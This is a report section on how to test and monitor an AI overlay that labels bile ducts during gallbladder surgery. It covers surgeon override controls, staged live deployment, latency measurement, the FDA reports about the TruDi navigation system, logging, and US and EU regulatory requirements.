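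The duct overlay also goes blank on purpose when it is too uncertain. To the surgeon, this can look the same as a frame with no duct found, or a crash. The screen should therefore distinguish "no duct found", "too uncertain to show" and "off". The tester can stop a clip at random and ask the surgeon which of the three applies. Cosma and colleagues also advise against any wording or colour that seems to give permission to cut, which is a good reason to reconsider green for the cystic duct.

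### Testing the physical override

Surgeons need to be able to remove an overlay when they notice an error in it. Khan and Mao's team kept the overlay off until someone pressed a foot pedal, and a second pedal controlled the confidence percentage. The overlay appeared on a separate screen, so the main picture never changed. The AI computer also took its video from the main monitor instead of the camera's processor, to avoid affecting the surgeon's picture.

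The need for this control was clear with the first patient, when the software extended its outline of the sella, where it is safe to enter, over a carotid artery. In two later cases, the computer failed to start before the operation, and the surgeons worked without it.

Pedals leave the hands free, but surgeons often already use a pedal for the electrosurgical instrument, and pressing the wrong one could send current through tissue. The override therefore needs its own test in a simulated operation, with the usual instruments and pedals in place. The limits below are examples.

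| What to test | Method | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the control | Ask for "overlay off" without warning, including when both hands are busy or blood covers the view | Correct control at the first attempt in 95% of trials, and never the electrosurgical pedal |
| Delay | Film the foot and the screen together | Overlay disappears within 0.2 seconds |
| What stays on screen | Look for leftover labels, percentages or frozen outlines | Only live video |
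| Computer failure | Disconnect the AI computer during a clip | No interruption to the main picture, and a clear "off" sign |
| Return to use | Move the camera while the overlay is off, then switch it on again | No outline from the earlier view |

By the rule of three, 60 trials without a wrong press show only that the error rate is probably below 5%. Several surgeons should take part, since 60 presses by one person mostly measure that person's habits.

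The plan's half-second limit on the overlay's own delay may be too loose. In Khan and Mao's system, processing took 50 to 100 milliseconds, and surgeons noticed a lag between the two screens in one operation. If software draws its outline on the live picture instead, a 100-millisecond delay puts the outline 3 mm behind tissue moving at 30 mm a second, which is enough to mark the wrong side of a narrow duct.

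Confidence percentages can lag further behind. Khan and Mao's team smoothed theirs over time so that the number didn't flicker. The tester should add sudden smoke to a clip and measure how long the old, high percentage stays on screen.

Surgeons may also want to remove one wrong label and keep the rest. Cosma and colleagues recommend that surgeons be able to hide the overlay, see the clean video and record that they disagree. Each of these functions needs a separate test, because a surgeon who can only switch everything off may leave a wrong label on screen to keep the useful ones.

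### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate can mean that surgeons find the software reliable, as developers may claim, or equally that they have stopped checking it. The two invented models below have the same override rate, and surgeons reject 1% of the correct outputs from each.

| | Good model, attentive surgeons | Poor model, inattentive surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 1% | 10% |
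| Wrong outputs that surgeons reject | 90% | 10% |
| **Override rate** | **1.9%** | **1.9%** |
| Wrong outputs that surgeons follow, as a share of all outputs | 0.1% | 9% |

Surgeons follow 90 times as many wrong outputs in the second column, but the override rate does not reflect this. A high rate is equally hard to interpret, since the model may be poor or the surgeons may distrust a good one. Some surgeons may also leave the overlay on and ignore it, which produces no overrides.

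The tester can tell these cases apart only by knowing which outputs were wrong. The tester already knows this in the simulated test, having chosen the errors. For override logs from real operations, someone has to review a sample of the outputs surgeons accepted as well as the ones they rejected.

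## Testing in live operations and monitoring after release

In a simulated test, the tester chooses which errors to introduce and knows the right answers. During a real operation, nobody may yet know which duct is which, the camera is sometimes removed for cleaning, and a wrong overlay can harm the patient. Developers therefore need to move toward routine use in stages, with a rule at each stage for when to stop.

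Cosma and colleagues propose such a pathway for gallbladder models, with a safety check before each new stage, but they give no numbers for the checks. The table applies this approach to the duct overlay, using invented limits.

| Stage | What it adds | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Errors under known conditions, in runs the tester can repeat | The model misses any pass limit in the plan |
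| Shadow mode | Unselected patients, real equipment, real delay | The AI computer disturbs the surgeon's picture once |
| Supervised display | How surgeons react when a patient is at stake | One swapped duct on screen in the last minute before a clip, or one failed override |
| Comparative trial | Whether surgery goes better with the overlay than without it | An independent committee finds excess harm, by a threshold fixed in advance |
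| Routine use | Rare injuries, new hospitals, the effect of updates | Two swapped ducts in 60 reviewed operations |

Surgeons can't see the overlay in shadow mode, so a model that swaps two ducts can't harm anyone. The tester keeps recording to measure how often swaps occur, and doesn't switch on the display if the rate exceeds the plan's limit. Once surgeons can see the overlay, a single swap is enough reason to pause and look for the cause. If the supervised stage has 40 operations, a model that swaps ducts in 5% of operations has an 87% chance of triggering the pause, compared with 18% for a model that swaps them in 0.5%. Some swaps become clear only after full dissection or an X-ray, so reviewers have to check each video before the next patient's operation.

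### How far gallbladder models have come

Cosma and colleagues searched for studies of gallbladder models up to August 2026 and sorted 39 of them by the furthest stage each had reached. Most, 24, had gone no further than offline or internal tests. Eight had tested a model on later operations, at outside hospitals or across several centres. Six had shown that a model could run live in the operating room, and one had followed a model after its release. None of the 39 had shown a benefit to patients.

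The six live studies differ a good deal. In two, surgeons saw landmarks on screen during 10 and 20 operations respectively, while another ran in shadow mode during three operations. The 39 studies represent fewer than 39 independent efforts, since several research programmes each produced a series of linked reports.

A model's performance can drop as soon as it is tested on data from outside its first test set. EndoDigest finds the moment when the surgeon divides the cystic duct, then saves a two-and-a-half-minute clip for later review. In the first test, reviewers could assess the critical view of safety (CVS) in 91% of clips from 100 operations. In a later test at four centres, reviewers could assess it in 75% of 144 clips, and the average timing error rose from 63 to 124 seconds.

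### Shadow mode

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-operation study. In November 2021, the team connected an NVIDIA computer to the endoscope system in a Strasbourg operating room. The computer received a copy of the video, so a crash could not affect the surgeon's picture. It ran models for surgical phase, instruments, anatomy and the critical view of safety (CVS) at the same time, at about 60 frames a second. Four surgeons took part, and none saw the models' output.

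The main outcome was the rate of malfunctions. None occurred, but with only three operations, the true rate could be as high as 63% per operation. The team judged the quality of the predictions by eye and gives no accuracy figures. All the patients went home the same day without complications, but this is no evidence for the models because the surgeons never saw the models' output. The study showed that the hardware could do the job, which was uncertain in 2021. In BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*, the team argues that researchers need to understand better how to fit predictions into the surgeon's work before promoting clinical use.

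A shadow study of the duct overlay would have to be much larger and enroll every consecutive patient, including emergencies. It should count the operations in which the model never received usable video, because a test on recorded video leaves those out.

The protocol also has to specify what the research staff should do if their screen suggests the surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct. Staying silent could be indefensible if the model is right, but speaking up ends shadow mode for that patient and might mislead the surgeon if the model is wrong. One workable rule is to have an independent surgeon look at the clean video and decide whether to speak, and to analyse that operation separately.

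### Delay, lost video and recovery

A system can process 60 frames a second and still show each result 300 milliseconds late, because several frames can be at different stages of processing at once. *Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms* (2025) suggests that operating-room AI needs to process a frame in under 200 milliseconds to be useful, but this limit covers only the model's share of the delay.

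If the camera's processor takes 40 milliseconds, video capture 30, the model 100, drawing the outline 10 and the monitor 30, the total delay from camera to screen is 210 milliseconds. The camera and monitor account for 70 milliseconds of this and delay the plain picture too, so an outline drawn on the live picture trails the tissue on screen by the other 140 milliseconds.

To measure the total delay, the tester points the endoscope at a model duct behind a shutter and wires a small lamp to light when the shutter opens. A camera running at 240 frames a second films the lamp and the monitor together, and the tester counts the frames from when the lamp lights to when the outline appears. The report should give the slowest 1% of several hundred trials as well as the average, because one late outline at the wrong moment matters more than a good average.

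The test should also last as long as a real operation. If video arrives at 25 frames a second and the software handles 24, a program that processes every frame falls one frame further behind each second. After ten minutes it is 600 frames behind, and the outline on screen is 24 seconds old. Software for live use has to skip old frames.

A developer who chooses a model's frame rate from its scores on recorded video may choose the wrong one for live use. *Revisiting the Evaluation Bias Introduced by Frame Sampling Strategies* (2025) tested SAM2 on the gallbladder, liver and graspers. Scoring on recorded video could make higher frame rates look worse, but 25 frames a second gave the best results when the predictions had to keep up with a continuous stream.

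Loss of video should be tested separately. The tester disconnects the signal for 0.2, 2 and 20 seconds and checks that the overlay disappears, that the screen shows "off", and that no old outline reappears when the picture returns. A frozen signal is harder to notice because, if the capture card keeps sending the same frame, the model produces a steady outline with steady confidence and scores very well on every measure of flicker. The software should therefore check that successive frames differ at least by sensor noise.

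Recovery after an obstruction is also harder to judge live than on a bench, where the tester can compare the output with a clean, uninterrupted run. Surgeons often withdraw the endoscope to wipe it and return at a different angle, so a model with memory may put the old label in the wrong place. Annotators can mark the first ten seconds after each return and record how long the model took to give a correct output and how many wrong labels it showed first. Cosma and colleagues found that the live studies reported delay, downtime, recovery and overrides inconsistently.

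### Supervised display

Showing the model's output to the surgeon can change the video the model receives. The surgeon may hold the camera still to steady the outline, or stop dissecting earlier because the display already colours the ducts. Good results in shadow mode, where the surgeon doesn't see the output, may therefore not hold once it is displayed.

Surgeons often accept wrong overlays in experiments, so the operating surgeon is a weak safeguard at this stage. A second experienced surgeon should watch the video without the overlay and have the authority to switch the overlay off. The study can reasonably begin with straightforward operations, but the plan should state when it will start including patients with inflamed gallbladders. Otherwise the team may finish this stage without testing the model on the patients most likely to need help.

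DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, sets out what researchers should report from early live studies of AI that supports clinical decisions:

- the intended use, the software version, its inputs and how it presents its output
- how the team chose patients and users, and what training the users had
- how the software fits into the clinical work, and any changes to it during the study
- how far users agreed with the output
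- errors, malfunctions and risks to patients
- how usable the software was, and how users' performance changed with practice.

Following the guideline makes a study easier to judge, but it doesn't ensure that a model is safe, because the guideline sets no pass limits or minimum number of patients. Mascagni and colleagues followed it, although their study design couldn't provide data on agreement or usability.

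### Comparative trials

A supervised study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have done equally well without the overlay. A trial needs about 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in major bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%. Surgeons who use the overlay on one patient may learn from it and operate differently on the next, so randomising surgeons or hospitals gives a cleaner comparison than randomising patients. If surgeons are randomised, each contributes 100 patients and the intracluster correlation is only 0.01, the total doubles from about 31,000 patients to about 62,000.

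A trial of whether surgeons achieve the CVS can be far smaller than one that measures injuries. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 patients per group before any allowance for clustering. Reviewers who don't know which group a video came from have to judge the view. Such a trial would not show whether injuries fall.

TrialX lists a planned randomised trial in Toronto with 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients at two hospitals. Surgeons in the AI group will each perform five operations with two models that give live guidance on dissection and the CVS. At an injury rate of 0.3%, the expected number of major injuries among 50 patients is 0.15, so the trial can provide evidence only about safety steps and surgeons' opinions. With so few surgeons, one unusually careful participant could also shift the result.

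The closest completed trial, *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), tested coaching rather than a live display. Cosma and colleagues report that it involved 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals, and that AI-supported coaching improved their performance ratings and raised the share who achieved the CVS.

If a committee checks a trial's results five times and stops whenever the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial early even when the overlay has no effect. Trials usually reduce this risk by setting a much stricter threshold for the early checks. Many also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, which suits an overlay because surgeons can operate without it.

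### SurgSmart in routine use

Cosma counted only one post-release study, which covers SurgSmart, a platform that scores the CVS during the operation. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) reports that its developers trained and tested the model on 377 videos from 17 hospitals, then installed it at three hospitals and collected videos from May to October 2024.

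| CVS condition | Accuracy | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| II | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| III | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The macro-average F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, even if one is rare. The wide gap for condition I suggests the model was much weaker on the rarer answer.

CVS scores rose at the three hospitals after the installation, and 15 of the 18 surgeons improved. If each surgeon had been as likely to get worse as better, 15 or more would improve only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But the study had no comparison group. Surgeons tend to take more care when they know they are being scored, and any training that came with the platform could have had the same effect. The evidence would be weaker still if the software itself produced the scores, because surgeons could learn to produce images that score well. The study did not measure whether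 bile duct injuries fell, and even 1,000 operations would include only one to three major injuries.

### What the TruDi reports can and can't prove

Injuries too rare to show up in a trial may first appear in reports to regulators. The TruDi Navigation System is an example of how hard such reports are to interpret. TruDi is a navigation tool for sinus surgery, not an endoscope vision model. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, and its AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points.

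A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, counted reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the TruDi surgical navigation system before and after its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. In about three years on the market without AI, TruDi drew seven malfunction reports and one injury report. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Those reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients by November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to the injuries.

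Reports rose ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years). Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation didn't change. The rise is alarming if use stayed level, but it still wouldn't show that the AI was the cause. A navigation system has to track instruments with or without AI, so a wrong position could come from the tracking. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail and that it may receive several about the same incident.

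The reports justify an investigation but can't settle it, and a low count would not prove safety. In three-quarters of the bile duct injuries that Way's team studied, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting anything was wrong. If a wrong overlay contributed to such an injury, the surgeon might never think to report the software. Reports about AI devices are also often about something other than the software. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

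### Logs and monitoring

An investigator who knew how many operations used TruDi and what the software displayed in each could answer many of the open questions about it. The duct overlay should keep a record of what it displays in each operation, starting with the first live one.

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every operation, including those with the overlay off | Rates per operation instead of bare counts |
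| Software version, thresholds and camera model | Tracing a rise in errors to an update or new equipment |
| Model output and confidence, including output the software hid | Checking whether the threshold still works |
| What was on screen, and how late it was | Reconstructing what the surgeon saw before an injury |
| Smoke, blood, glare and darkness, measured automatically, with surgeons grading a sample | Error and override rates for each condition |
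| Each override, with a reason the surgeon adds afterwards | Separating wrong output from clutter or distraction |
| Lost video, frozen video and restarts | Downtime |
| Inflammation grade, variant anatomy, and later leaks or injuries | Results for difficult patients |

Reviewers also need to check a random sample of operations, because a low override rate can mean that surgeons aren't paying attention. Suppose they review 20 operations a month, and a new camera raises the swap rate from 0.5% to 5%. They have a 64% chance of finding at least one swap in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. Suspending the overlay after one swap in 60 operations would therefore catch most models with a 5% swap rate, but it would also suspend a model still at 0.5% about a quarter of the time. Requiring two swaps would cut these false suspensions to about 4% and still catch the worse model 81%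 of the time. Every swap should still lead to a review.

Three months is a long time to display a faulty overlay. Cosma and colleagues recommend also tracking image quality, confidence, alert frequency and disagreement with surgeons, all of which can shift within days of a camera change. A shift doesn't prove that accuracy has dropped, but reviewers can use it to decide when to check more videos. Cosma and colleagues also advise retesting after every update, with more testing for larger changes.

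### US and EU requirements in December 2026

US rules don't require every developer to complete these stages. Reuters reports that makers of most AI devices don't have to test them on patients before selling them, because they can cite similar devices that the FDA has already authorised.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final since August 2025, is nonbinding guidance on updates to AI devices. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. The maker can then release the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Retraining the duct overlay for a new camera could fit such a plan, but advice on where to cut would be a new use and would need a new application.

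In a broader document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks makers to describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant subgroups, explain the software's limits to users and plan how to monitor performance after release. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version since. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

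An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 mentions shadow mode by name. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible evidence, from tests on past patient data through shadow deployment to randomised trials. The FDA paper covers only generative AI and does not commit the agency to any action.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about robustness and human oversight. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and as resilient as possible to faults in the system and its surroundings. For an overlay, these would presumably include smoke and blood. The article sets no numerical limit. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act also requires automatic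 logs, which hospitals must keep for at least six months. That is short for this use, because a scarred bile duct can take longer to cause symptoms.

These duties do not yet apply to surgical overlays. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. European device law requires that assessment for most software that guides treatment. The amendment also limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to work out the details. A system on the market before the 2028 date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

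Until then, overlays in Europe fall under the existing device law, which already requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after release. Developers preparing for the AI Act have little technical detail to work from. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.
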